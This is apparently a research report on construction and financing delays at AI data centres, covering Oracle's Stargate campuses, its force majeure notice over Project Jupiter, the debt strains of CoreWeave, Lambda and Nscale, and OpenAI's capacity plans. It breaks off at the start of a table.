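When the building and its power supply are built in parallel, the slower one sets the opening date. Suppose the building takes 18 months, the power supply takes 24, and installing and testing the chips then takes another six. The data centre opens after 30 months. Finishing the building in 12 months wouldn't make it open any sooner, because the building would just wait a year for power instead of six months. Each month saved on the power supply would bring the opening a month closer, until the power supply took only 18 months, the same as the building.

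Overlapping the work saves time but creates more ways for the project to be late. If the building, power supply and chips each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all three are ready on time is only 51%.

The first building at Shackelford shows roughly how long each stage takes. The dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, which combines satellite images with filings to the Texas building regulator.

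| Stage at Building 1 | Date | Months since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | August 2025 | |
| Steel frame just started | January 2026 | 5.5 |
| Roofing under way | April 2026 | 3 |
| Construction complete, according to the filing | February 2027 | 10 |
| Fully operational, estimated | August 2027 | 6 |

The whole process takes a little over two years, including 16 months after work on the roof begins. Satellite images are much better for identifying sites that have barely been started than sites that are nearly ready, because a building with a roof looks much the same from above whether its switchgear is installed or still at the factory.

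Shackelford's construction pace is ordinary. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites.

Epoch AI measures the time a campus takes to reach one gigawatt from the first visible clearing or construction to the earliest date on which the whole site can draw that much power. Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024, and Epoch projected in April that it would reach its full 1.2 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, about two and a quarter years later. At Shackelford, five of the ten buildings would together draw roughly one gigawatt. Epoch expects the fifth to open in March 2028, 31 months after clearing began but only seven months after the first building opens. The later buildings follow quickly because crews work on several at once and can share the roads, power lines and gas supply.

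### Disputed dates in Texas

In December 2025, people familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Oracle had moved the completion of some of its data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. They mostly blamed shortages of labour and materials (Bloomberg Law, *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028*, 2025). Oracle replied that there had been "no delays to any sites required to meet our contractual commitments" and that it had agreed the sites and delivery dates with OpenAI.

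Both accounts could be true. If the contract gives Oracle until 2028, a campus could fall a year behind Oracle's plan without Oracle breaching the contract. The contract is private, so outsiders can't check which deadline is binding. In April, Epoch projected that all four unfinished campuses would be complete in late 2028. This fits Bloomberg's report but doesn't show what Oracle originally intended.

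Vantage planned for the first building at Shackelford to enter service in the second half of 2026, according to w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025). In early April 2026, the satellite analysis company SynMax found that builders had cleared six plots but only one showed signs of development. SynMax thought Vantage might deliver one building by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic, as Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports, citing the Financial Times.

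Epoch saw more progress in an image from 14 April, with steel frames going up on three buildings and a roof on one. But Epoch had only two high-resolution images of the site, so small differences between the two readings mean little. The filing with the Texas regulator is better evidence for the first building. It supports SynMax's later date, with construction finishing on 15 February 2027.

The length of the delay depends on what Vantage meant by entering service. Epoch interprets this as handing the finished building to the tenant. In that case, the building will be six weeks to seven and a half months late, depending on when in the second half of 2026 Vantage had planned to deliver it. If Vantage meant that the chips would be running, the delay will be seven and a half months to more than a year.

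An outsider using Epoch's usual method could easily have accepted the earlier date. The method assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. If workers had finished the roof in June 2026, it would have predicted first operation in November. Epoch's estimate based on the filing is nine months later, partly because some chips may start running before a building is fully operational.

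OpenAI responded to SynMax's findings by saying its construction programme was "on schedule", and Oracle said every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". Neither statement included a date for any building, so both are hard to check against the filing.

SynMax also saw slow progress at Milam County, where only one building was under construction. OpenAI had announced that Milam County and Lordstown together could reach 1.5 gigawatts by 2027, but Epoch now projects that Milam County will not be complete until late 2028. SoftBank's energy subsidiary, SB Energy, is building the Milam County site and told the Financial Times that the work was on schedule.

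Abilene is the best evidence that Oracle and its partners can build quickly. Crusoe had half the campus running within about two years of starting, and each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. That decision moved its future capacity from a campus with working buildings to sites where less had been built, though the expansion itself never became a late Oracle project. Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 megawatts, which shows that in 2026 a developer could quickly find another large tenant for a good site.

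### Workers, equipment and electricity

Construction executives have reported since late 2025 that data centre sites lack electricians and pipe fitters. These workers are needed most during the long period after the roof goes on, so a shortage can delay a building that looks almost finished. Oracle's four unfinished campuses are all projected to finish in late 2028, so they will probably need the most electricians at about the same time. Shackelford is only 20 kilometres from Abilene, and the two campuses compete for the same local workers, though crews could move to Shackelford as Abilene finishes.

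Developers can pay more to attract workers from other projects, but this leaves those projects with fewer workers, because training an electrician takes years.

Developers can't easily replace a late transformer or switchgear unit with one that is available sooner, because manufacturers build large units to order for a particular voltage and layout. Without the transformer, the racks it would supply have no power, even if the chips have arrived. Developers can protect themselves by ordering before they have all their permits, but they may then own expensive equipment for a site they can't use.

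Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centres in some US regions wait up to five years for a connection, according to Construction Owners, a trade publication. That is about as long as OpenAI's contract with Oracle. Plans for at least three of the seven Stargate sites therefore include generating electricity from natural gas on the premises. VoltaGrid, a power company, is a partner in the Shackelford project.

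Developers that generate power on site can avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they may have to wait for equipment. Many on-site plants use turbines derived from jet engines, and customers who ordered the engines in 2025 can expect delivery between 2028 and 2030. A campus due to open in 2027 would have needed to order earlier or choose another technology. Gas plants also need air permits and a pipeline, so developers may have to wait for an environmental regulator and a gas company too.

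Local opposition can delay construction further by turning a routine permit into a public hearing or a lawsuit. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and residents have opposed the Michigan campus. To ease concerns about water, at least six Stargate sites will cool their chips with liquid that circulates in a closed loop and does not evaporate. Epoch expects this design and the on-site power plants to save time but make the campuses more expensive.

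These problems are common across the industry. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes shortages of equipment and labour and growing public opposition, and Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60% of planned capacity to open over the next two years.

### New Mexico: buildings without power

Project Jupiter, the campus in Doña Ana County, has the most serious known delay. Its developers are Stack Infrastructure, which belongs to the investment firm Blue Owl, and BorderPlex Digital Assets. They plan to build four large data centres at a total cost of about $165 billion. Oracle would lease them and OpenAI would use them.

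The developers first planned to power the campus with gas turbines and diesel generators. In March 2026, New Mexico's environment officials chose to hold a public hearing on the air permits and postponed their decision by several months (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). The State Land Office denied five applications related to the project, including requests to run the gas pipeline across state land, according to ConstructConnect, which covers the construction industry. Staff at the federal energy regulator also objected that the pipeline company's filing lacked documents on historic preservation.

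On 27 April, Oracle (2026) announced that fuel cells from Bloom Energy would replace the turbines and generators. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Oracle promised up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, with lower water use and less effect on local air. The developers withdrew the old permit applications the same day, and in July Oracle (2026) urged the state to approve the updated application.

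The new design still needed an air permit and the same gas. In July, Bowling's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026) reported that the public hearing on the permit would be held in Sunland Park in October. That month the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that gas supply problems could delay the campus by one or two years, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). In August the pipeline company postponed the start of service from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027. By then the state land commissioner had refused the route twice, citing water use and emissions, as The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reports.

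The permit also went to court. New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the permit proceedings. It then refused to let them partly resume, Bowling (2026) reported on 1 September in *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*. On 17 September the court unanimously lifted the halt and rejected an environmental group's challenge, according to Salas (2026) in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*.

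That ruling removed one obstacle, but the project still needed a permit. Construction of the power plant had not begun by mid-October (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). In early November the state and the developers jointly asked to postpone the hearing, the first time the developers had wanted to delay the permit process (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). The buildings they had already put up still had no power.

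The project's first phase was due to start in November 2026. By September it was running at least seven months late, according to Huxiu's *甲骨文巨型数据中心项目遭遇不可抗力，恐无法按期完工* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times and Bloomberg. A seven-month delay would push the start to June 2027, the end of the period in which the first contractual deadline falls, and any further delay would miss that deadline. A start by June looks unlikely, because the project had no permit in early November and gas will arrive in February at the earliest.

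Some of the opposition concerns water and air quality. Residents were also angry that the county had approved the project before they learned that Oracle and OpenAI were involved. The developers may have avoided early controversy by keeping the companies' names private, but they then needed further permits from officials who faced a more suspicious public.

### What the force majeure notice changes

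On 24 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle, the tenant, had sent the developer, Stack, a force majeure notice over delays in securing power. Developers normally send these notices to tenants to explain why a building is late, but Oracle sent this one because the contract makes it responsible for the electricity.

Oracle's force majeure notice concerns when it must start paying full rent. Oracle does not want to leave the project, and a person familiar with the contract told Reuters that it cannot end the lease under any circumstances, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026).

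| | If the notice fails | If the notice succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Payments during development | End when full rent begins | Continue for longer |
| Full rent | Starts on the original date | Starts later, for the same number of years |
| Oracle's right to leave | None | None |
| Interest on the project's debt | Oracle covers it | Oracle covers it |

If the power is late, Oracle must pay carrying costs instead of rent for up to three years. These payments cover interest for the lenders and a return for Blue Owl, which has about $3 billion of its own capital in the project. Blue Owl earns 9% a year during development and expects around 11% once the campus is complete.

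More than 20 banks provided an $18 billion loan for the project at the end of 2025, at 2.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing, according to ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026). If the benchmark were 4% and the developers had drawn the whole loan, Oracle's carrying costs would look like this:

| Payment | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
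| Interest | 6.5% of $18 billion | $1.17 billion |
| Blue Owl's return | 9% of $3 billion | $0.27 billion |
| Total | | $1.44 billion |

A three-year delay would cost Oracle about $4.3 billion for a campus it could not use. Force majeure would not release Oracle from these payments. The difference between 9% and 11% on Blue Owl's capital is only $60 million a year, but full rent probably also repays some of the loan, so postponing full rent could save Oracle considerably more cash.

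This arrangement protects lenders much better than the one at Lake Mariner, where the developer has to pay the interest until a building opens. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, Oracle pays even though the site has no electricity. Oracle has told investors that it pays nothing on leases before delivery, which may be accurate for rent but doesn't apply to these other payments.

The protection has limits. If the three years begin at the first deadline, they end in the first half of 2030. SemiAnalysis predicted a delay of one or two years, which would fall within that period. The loan runs for four years, to about the end of 2029, and the borrower can extend it by two. If completion slipped two years from late 2028, the developers would need that extension.

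Lenders had become nervous before the notice. The banks had planned to sell most of the loan to other investors, but demand was weak and they kept more of it than they wanted. Traders valued the debt at no more than 90 cents on the dollar, so a bank would lose at least $100 million on each $1 billion it sold. A buyer at 90 cents would earn roughly six percentage points above the benchmark until the end of 2029, compared with the original 2.5. Investors wanted this higher return for the risk even though Oracle was responsible for the interest.

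Oracle's notice is far from certain to succeed. In guidance on AI data centres under New York and Delaware law, the law firm Quinn Emanuel advises companies giving such notices to record what caused the delay and what they did to limit it. Opponents can argue that the event was foreseeable, that it did not cause the delay, or that the clause offers less relief than the company wants.

To explain the delay, Oracle can point to a court order, repeated refusals by a state official and a pipeline outside its control. But Oracle took responsibility for power in a contract for a site that needed new permits and gas, so a delay in getting them was foreseeable. It changed the power design in April 2026, which required a fresh application, and the developers later asked to postpone the hearing. These facts make it harder to blame outsiders for every month of delay, though they don't defeat the claim.

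Oracle said publicly the same day that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule". This is hard to reconcile with a first phase seven months behind, unless Oracle was referring to the opening of the full campus in 2028. Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project. The notice may have been precautionary, since a company can lose its right to relief if it waits until it misses a deadline to give notice.

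### Oracle between its landlords and OpenAI

Oracle's shares closed about 3.5% lower on the day of Bloomberg's report. The carrying costs alone would justify little of that fall, but a late campus also postpones the revenue Oracle needs to pay for its buildings and chips.

The $300 billion contract covers 4.5 gigawatts over roughly five years, or about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. The 4.5 gigawatts are probably critical IT load, because the four unfinished campuses would have a combined IT load of about 4.8 gigawatts if they all used power as Shackelford does. On the same basis, Project Jupiter would have about 1.5 gigawatts and bring in around $20 billion a year. Delaying the whole campus by a year would therefore postpone revenue worth about 14 times the added carrying costs.

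Even a delay to a single building can hold up a lot of revenue. Each of Shackelford's ten buildings has 140 megawatts of critical IT load, worth about $155 million a month at the contract's average price. If the first building opens in August 2027 instead of February, more than $900 million of Oracle's revenue will be delayed. The effect on profit would be much smaller because Oracle would save some costs, particularly if it had not yet bought the chips.

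Oracle has less money to absorb such delays than the other hyperscalers. In the quarter to August 2026 it spent $28.5 billion on buildings and equipment, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and spent $5 billion more cash than its operations generated (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said Oracle was "in the most tenuous of cash positions of all the major hyperscalers." The others were under pressure too, and Epoch projected in June that the five hyperscalers' combined investment would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

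Huxiu puts Oracle's debt at about $167 billion. OpenAI's payments would average $60 billion a year, so the debt equals nearly three years of those payments, before Oracle pays for electricity, rent and staff. Each percentage point of interest on the debt costs $1.67 billion a year, though a rise in rates would affect existing fixed-rate loans only when Oracle refinances them. The debt figure probably excludes the loan for Project Jupiter, because the borrower is a separate project company.

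Investors can insure Oracle's debt with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. By September 2026 their price had repeatedly hit record highs. Banks also buy swaps to offset the risk of loans they can't sell, so a high price does not mean that default is likely. But Oracle will probably have to pay higher interest when it borrows again, and it still has several campuses to fill with chips.

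In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that most of Oracle's spending was going to data centres for OpenAI, and that investors were already questioning how Oracle would pay for them after its cloud revenue fell short of expectations. In September 2026, Ader was concerned that Oracle would have to wait longer to turn its backlog of signed contracts into revenue.

A large part of that backlog depends on OpenAI. Annual payments under the Oracle contract alone would average almost four times OpenAI's estimated cloud spending in 2025. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow enormously to cover this, and other suppliers also expect to be paid. Microsoft's backlog also relies heavily on OpenAI, but Microsoft has much larger profits from its other businesses.

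If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still own the chips and could rent them to someone else. That would have been easy in late 2026, when rental prices were high and Microsoft was already willing to take the space OpenAI gave up in Abilene. It would be much harder if demand for AI had fallen, as is also true of Anthropic's leased chips.

The buildings would burden Oracle for longer, as they would Microsoft. If Oracle's leases ran for 15 years, and OpenAI paid every bill for five years and then left, Oracle would need to find other customers for the last ten.

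Oracle could lose its customer sooner if it delivers late. Contracts for computing capacity often let the customer leave if service doesn't start on time, and Google kept such a right when it agreed to rent from SpaceX. OpenAI and Oracle have not published their terms. If OpenAI has a similar right, it could withdraw from the New Mexico campus after a long enough delay, while Oracle would still be bound by the lease.

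## CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale: smaller suppliers under strain

Oracle has an established software business to draw on when a campus falls behind schedule. Neoclouds have much less to draw on, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both placed very large orders with them. CoreWeave delivered one site behind schedule in 2025, and investors sold off its shares and bonds in October 2026. Lambda and Nscale have each signed a contract with Anthropic worth more than $30 billion, but neither contract is certain to go ahead.

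### One late building

On 10 November 2025, CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion (Gerut, 2025, *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*). An outside developer was behind schedule on a powered shell, a building that has electricity but no computers yet. CoreWeave would not name the developer when analysts asked.

A month later the Wall Street Journal described a delay at Denton, north of Dallas. Core Scientific, once a large bitcoin miner, was building a 260-megawatt campus there for CoreWeave, which planned to rent the capacity to OpenAI. Summer rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete and set the project back about 60 days, according to The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Completion slipped by several months. Blockspace's *Summer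 weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* adds that a transformer fire may have contributed. Denton is very probably the site behind the lower forecast, though CoreWeave has not confirmed it.

CoreWeave's customer agreed to move both the delivery date and the end of the contract back, so the contract kept its full value and length. The example below shows how this affects a supplier's cash. It assumes a five-year contract worth $250 million a quarter and $2.8 billion of equipment bought with an 8% loan.

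| Quarter | Revenue if on time | Revenue if one quarter late | Interest on the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 million | 0 | $56 million |
| 2 to 20 | $250 million each | $250 million each | Falls as the supplier repays |
| 21 | 0 | $250 million | None, if the supplier has repaid |
| Total revenue | $5 billion | $5 billion | |

The supplier must find the first $56 million elsewhere. The missing $250 million arrives five years later, when it is worth about $170 million in today's money, discounted at the same 8%. The delay therefore costs the supplier roughly $80 million, even though the contract still pays the same total.

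The equipment and interest figures are close to CoreWeave's own. Its stock of infrastructure not yet in service grew by $2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which it attributed to the late building, and the interest rate on its newest loan was four percentage points above a benchmark rate. The delay improved that quarter's operating profit because CoreWeave had not yet started paying for the building. It warned that the effect would reverse when large sites opened, because a data centre incurs costs before it earns revenue.

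The damage was small. CoreWeave's 2025 revenue came to $5.1 billion, within its lowered forecast and about 3% below the midpoint of the previous one. Michael Intrator, its chief executive, argued that each late building would matter less as the company grew. Denton's 260 megawatts equalled 44% of CoreWeave's active capacity in September 2025, but only 17% of the 1.5 gigawatts it had running by mid-2026. His argument holds if delays at different sites are unrelated. On the same call, however, Intrator blamed a single data centre and also called the problem systemic. If it is systemic, growth gives CoreWeave less protection than he suggested.

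### More orders, dearer debt

CoreWeave has had no trouble finding customers since then. The quarterly figures are from its own results, as reported in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). The shares of revenue are calculated.

| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
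|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.36 billion | $2.08 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Interest | $0.31 billion | $0.54 billion | $0.64 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 26% | 25% | 23% |
| Net loss | $0.11 billion | $0.74 billion | $0.63 billion | $0.71 billion |
| Contracted future revenue | $55.6 billion | $99.4 billion | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

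Interest has taken about a quarter of revenue throughout, so sales have kept up with borrowing. But CoreWeave's debt rose from about $25 billion in March 2026 to $46.9 billion in September, and its third-quarter operating income of $207 million covered only a quarter of its interest for the period. Operating income overstates the strain because it subtracts the falling value of chips CoreWeave has already bought, one of its biggest expenses, which uses no cash. Before that expense, its adjusted earnings in the third quarter of 2025 were 2.7 times its interest. The danger is in the next round of investment, which CoreWeave expects to total $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its revenue for the year.

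On 14 October 2026, US inflation figures came out higher than expected and CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5%. Bonds the company had sold in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*). The yield on another of its bonds passed 16% the next day. By 10 November the shares had lost more than 40% in a month (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

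The annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to around 10% of the amount insured. BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) converts this price into a nearly 63% chance that the company defaults within five years. That figure depends on how much lenders would recover. If they recovered half, an insurer would break even at a default rate of 20% a year, which gives a five-year probability of 1 − e^(−0.2 × 5), or 63%. If they recovered only a fifth, the same price would imply about 46%. Insurers also charge extra for taking on the risk, so both percentages overstate the default risk they expect.

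Borrowing another $10 billion at 16% instead of 9.675% would cost CoreWeave about $630 million more a year. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026), John Atkins of PitchBook said investors were worried about debt the company would have to refinance at very high rates. Intrator wrote to staff the same day that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company.

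In November CoreWeave said it would sell no more unsecured bonds through 2027 at such yields. It was instead preparing a loan backed by a specific set of customer contracts. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7 to 7.5%, half the yield on its unsecured bonds, because the lenders would have first claim on payments under those contracts. Unsecured bondholders depend on whatever is left, so each new loan of this kind leaves less for them.

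The rest of the money is to come mainly from customers and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits between November and the following January. A customer that pays in advance is lending to its supplier, and could lose both the money and the compute unless the contract protects the deposit. When CoreWeave delivers that $9 billion of compute, it will record the revenue but receive no new cash.

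### Lambda's building and Nvidia's lease

Lambda, which is much smaller than CoreWeave, has a $34.9 billion contract with Anthropic. The contract covers about 350 megawatts at Beacon Point, a campus Hut 8 is building in Nueces County, Texas. A source confirmed the agreement to Reuters on 31 August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026).

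Press accounts disagree about who rents the building from Hut 8. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia would hold the lease, and Outlook Business notes that the Financial Times had already named Nvidia as Hut 8's tenant. The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) reports that Lambda holds the lease and Nvidia is securing the capacity through a separate arrangement.

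Hut 8 signed a 15-year lease for the first half of the campus in May with a tenant it called a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). In July, Hut 8 (2026) announced that the same tenant had taken the second half, for a total of 704 megawatts and $19.6 billion. A tenant with such a strong credit rating cannot be Lambda, a start-up whose bankers had trouble selling even $300 million of bonds for another of its data centres. Hut 8 has not named the tenant, so the evidence that it is Nvidia still comes from the two newspapers, but nothing in Hut 8's statements conflicts with their reports. Lambda probably occupies its half under an agreement with Nvidia, which may be what The Next Web's version describes.

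Nvidia could afford to pay rent on an empty building for a year or two if doing so secured a large chip order. Rent on half of the Beacon Point campus averages about $650 million a year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure will soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 after inking $35B cloud deal with Lambda* (2026). At that rate, building and equipping half the campus would cost roughly $28 billion to $35 billion, much of which would go to Nvidia for chips.

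The lease also helped Hut 8 borrow. The company raised about $7.5 billion of investment-grade debt for Beacon Point and its River Bend site, according to AskFuzz, a stock-market news site. Those lenders can rely on a rich tenant for repayment, whatever happens to Lambda.

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that Lambda had missed a deadline and that Anthropic could now cancel the agreement, but did not currently intend to. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) describes the deadline as one for completing the data centre. That is unlikely, because Hut 8 never planned to connect the campus to the grid before the first quarter of 2027, and a contract from late August would hardly have required a finished building by early November. Lambda more likely had to secure its right to the building by then, which it could have failed to do even if construction was on schedule.

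If Anthropic did cancel, Lambda would lose an order far too large to replace easily. Hut 8 would still collect rent from its tenant. Nvidia, assuming it is the tenant, would have to find another company to fill the building with Nvidia chips, which would have been easy in late 2026.

### Nscale's missing loan

Nscale, based in London, has no such arrangement. Its contract, which Anthropic values at up to $44.6 billion, covers about 460 megawatts in West Virginia with Nvidia's newest Rubin chips. A source confirmed to AFP that it runs for six years (eNCA, *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*, 2026). At its maximum value, the contract comes to about $16 million per megawatt per year, a fifth more than the average in OpenAI's contract with Oracle, though Nscale's chips are newer.

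Before Nscale can build, three parties have to commit, and each has good reason to wait for another.

1. A lender wants to see a customer who is bound to pay, because Nscale has little else to repay the loan with.
2. Anthropic is bound to pay only if Nscale finds the money and delivers the site on time.
3. Nscale cannot finish the site or buy the chips without the loan.

Companies usually escape from this circle by signing all the agreements conditionally, so that they take effect on the same day. The lender promises to lend if the customer's contract is in force, and the customer's contract comes into force if the lender lends. Lawyers can draft this easily, but the lender still faces the risk that, after that day, the building will be late and Anthropic will walk away.

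The size of the contract does not settle that question. At $80 billion per gigawatt, the bottom of Huang's range, 460 megawatts would cost about $37 billion. Repaying that over six years at 8% interest would take about $8 billion a year, but Anthropic would pay at most about $7.4 billion. Nscale would also have to cover electricity and staff from that income. At the top of the range, the project would cost more than the whole contract. Huang's figures are round numbers and include buildings that last for decades, so a lender could reasonably count on some value after the sixth year. But the lender would be relying on the price of six-year-old chips, or on Anthropic renewing.

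Somebody therefore has to take the first loss. Broadcom did so for Anthropic's chip leases by providing a backstop, and Nvidia seems to have done so for Lambda's building by taking the lease. CoreWeave's customers do so by paying deposits. Nscale could also raise more money from its shareholders so that lenders cover less of the cost. By mid-November, Nscale had not announced enough of any of these kinds of support to meet Anthropic's condition.

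Intrator told analysts in 2025 that CoreWeave avoids the problem by arranging the building, power, chips and financing before it signs a customer. A start-up that wants its first very large contract cannot wait that long, because Anthropic would have bought from someone else. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, relays the Financial Times' criticism that AI companies rushing to get compute turned to inexperienced suppliers without properly checking whether their projects were feasible. The conditions in Anthropic's contract are some evidence that it did see the risk, but they limit what it would pay and do not provide the missing compute.

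### What a right to cancel is worth

A right to cancel saves a customer money only if the customer can buy the same thing for less or no longer wants it. The Nscale contract price is about $7.5 billion a year. If Anthropic could cancel just before the site opened and rent the same capacity elsewhere for six years, it would save money only if the new contract cost less than that.

| Price of replacement capacity | Cost per year | Result of cancelling, over six years |
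|---|---|---|
| 30% lower | $5.25 billion | Saves $13.5 billion |
| The same | $7.5 billion | No difference |
| 50% higher | $11.25 billion | Costs an extra $22.5 billion |

In late 2026 Anthropic's situation was close to the one in the bottom row of the table. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that prices for the latest Nvidia chips were "setting new highs" and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. Anthropic was already paying a premium for compute at short notice, so it had little reason to exercise a right that would leave it worse off.

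Time matters at least as much as price. Hut 8 expects to finish the first hall at Beacon Point in the third quarter of 2027 and has a target of the second quarter of 2028 for the second phase, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease*. Lambda's half should open between those dates. A replacement site started from empty land in November 2026 would take about two years and open in late 2028. If Lambda has the earlier halls, it could be a year late and still open before the replacement. Until then, Anthropic's only gain from cancelling would be a smaller future bill.

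The right still has some value, because a slump could both lower prices and stop Nscale from raising its loan, which would free Anthropic to leave when it could get lower prices elsewhere. If there is a one in five chance of both happening, with prices falling 30%, the right is worth about $2.7 billion to Anthropic today, or 6% of the contract. If Nscale delivers on time, the right would probably expire when the building opens.

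Anthropic can also use it to bargain. A supplier that has missed a deadline may offer a lower price, or first claim on other capacity, to keep its customer. If OpenAI was the customer at Denton, it accepted new dates in 2025. CoreWeave did not disclose whether the customer had a right to leave or received anything for staying. Prices were rising, so the existing contract's lower price was worth waiting a few months for.

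The right is worth $2.7 billion to Anthropic, but Nscale and its lenders carry that amount as a risk, and the lenders will want a higher interest rate or a guarantor in return. So the clause that protects Anthropic from an underfunded supplier also makes it harder for that supplier to raise money.

### From hundreds to a handful

Some executives expect the hundreds of neoclouds to shrink to between seven and ten, according to the technology news outlet The Information, cited by 정. The executives are unnamed, and any who run large neoclouds have an interest in telling customers that the small ones will disappear. But small neoclouds are clearly under financial pressure. If CoreWeave, with $132.5 billion of orders, had to pay 15% on unsecured debt, a neocloud with a few thousand chips and no famous customer would struggle to borrow on any terms.

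There is also good evidence that large companies will keep neoclouds going when they need them. CoreWeave's customers are paying deposits and added more than $25 billion of net new commitments early in the third quarter of 2026 (The Energy Mag). Under a 2025 agreement, Nvidia pays for certain CoreWeave capacity if nobody else rents it, which lets CoreWeave offer start-ups short contracts without the financial risk of idle machines. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

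The two sets of evidence are compatible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have reason to rescue a supplier with hundreds of megawatts under construction, but no reason to rescue the two-hundredth largest neocloud, so their help could leave only the handful of companies that the executives predict. That help may not last. Nvidia paused a revenue-sharing programme for cloud providers in late August after staff raised antitrust concerns, and labs will put up with late suppliers only while chips are scarce.

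A shake-out among neoclouds would barely change the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for all AI chips. If neoclouds own 10% of the world's AI compute, their share adds less than one point to the index when split equally among 300 companies, and 14 points when split equally among seven. The index for the neocloud rental market alone would be high, because CoreWeave is so much bigger than the others. If seven companies remained and CoreWeave had 40% of their capacity, with the other six sharing the rest equally, it would be 2,200, well above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

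Who takes over the failed companies' chips matters more than how many neoclouds survive. If Microsoft, with 17.5% of world compute, bought the neoclouds' entire 10%, the concentration index for all AI chips would rise from about 1,300 to 1,750. A hyperscaler is a likely buyer, since few others could pay. OpenAI or Anthropic would then be renting the same machines from a company that also competes with them.

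The effect of a neocloud's failure on a lab also depends on what the neocloud owned. Chips that are already running are still valuable, and lenders who seize them will want a paying tenant as soon as possible, so the lab might lose little more than a few weeks and a favourable price. But if Nscale failed before raising its loan, its unfinished site would have no chips for anyone to take over, and Anthropic would be 460 megawatts short, with about two years to wait for a replacement.

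## OpenAI's capacity plan: how a late building delays models

When a data centre is late or a supplier fails, a lab has less compute than it planned. The delay to its models depends on how fast the lab is growing and what it uses the compute for. OpenAI is the easiest lab to study because it is the only one that has published its power capacity year by year.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 30

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), puts the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Electrical power grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more per watt, an improvement of roughly a third a year.

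In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo comparing its capacity with Anthropic's. OpenAI expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts in 2027 and roughly 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Edge Singapore. The table uses 12 gigawatts for the end of 2027, as Epoch AI does in its example, and assumes chips keep improving by a third a year.

| Period | Power capacity | Growth in power per year | Growth in compute per year |
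|---|---|---|---|
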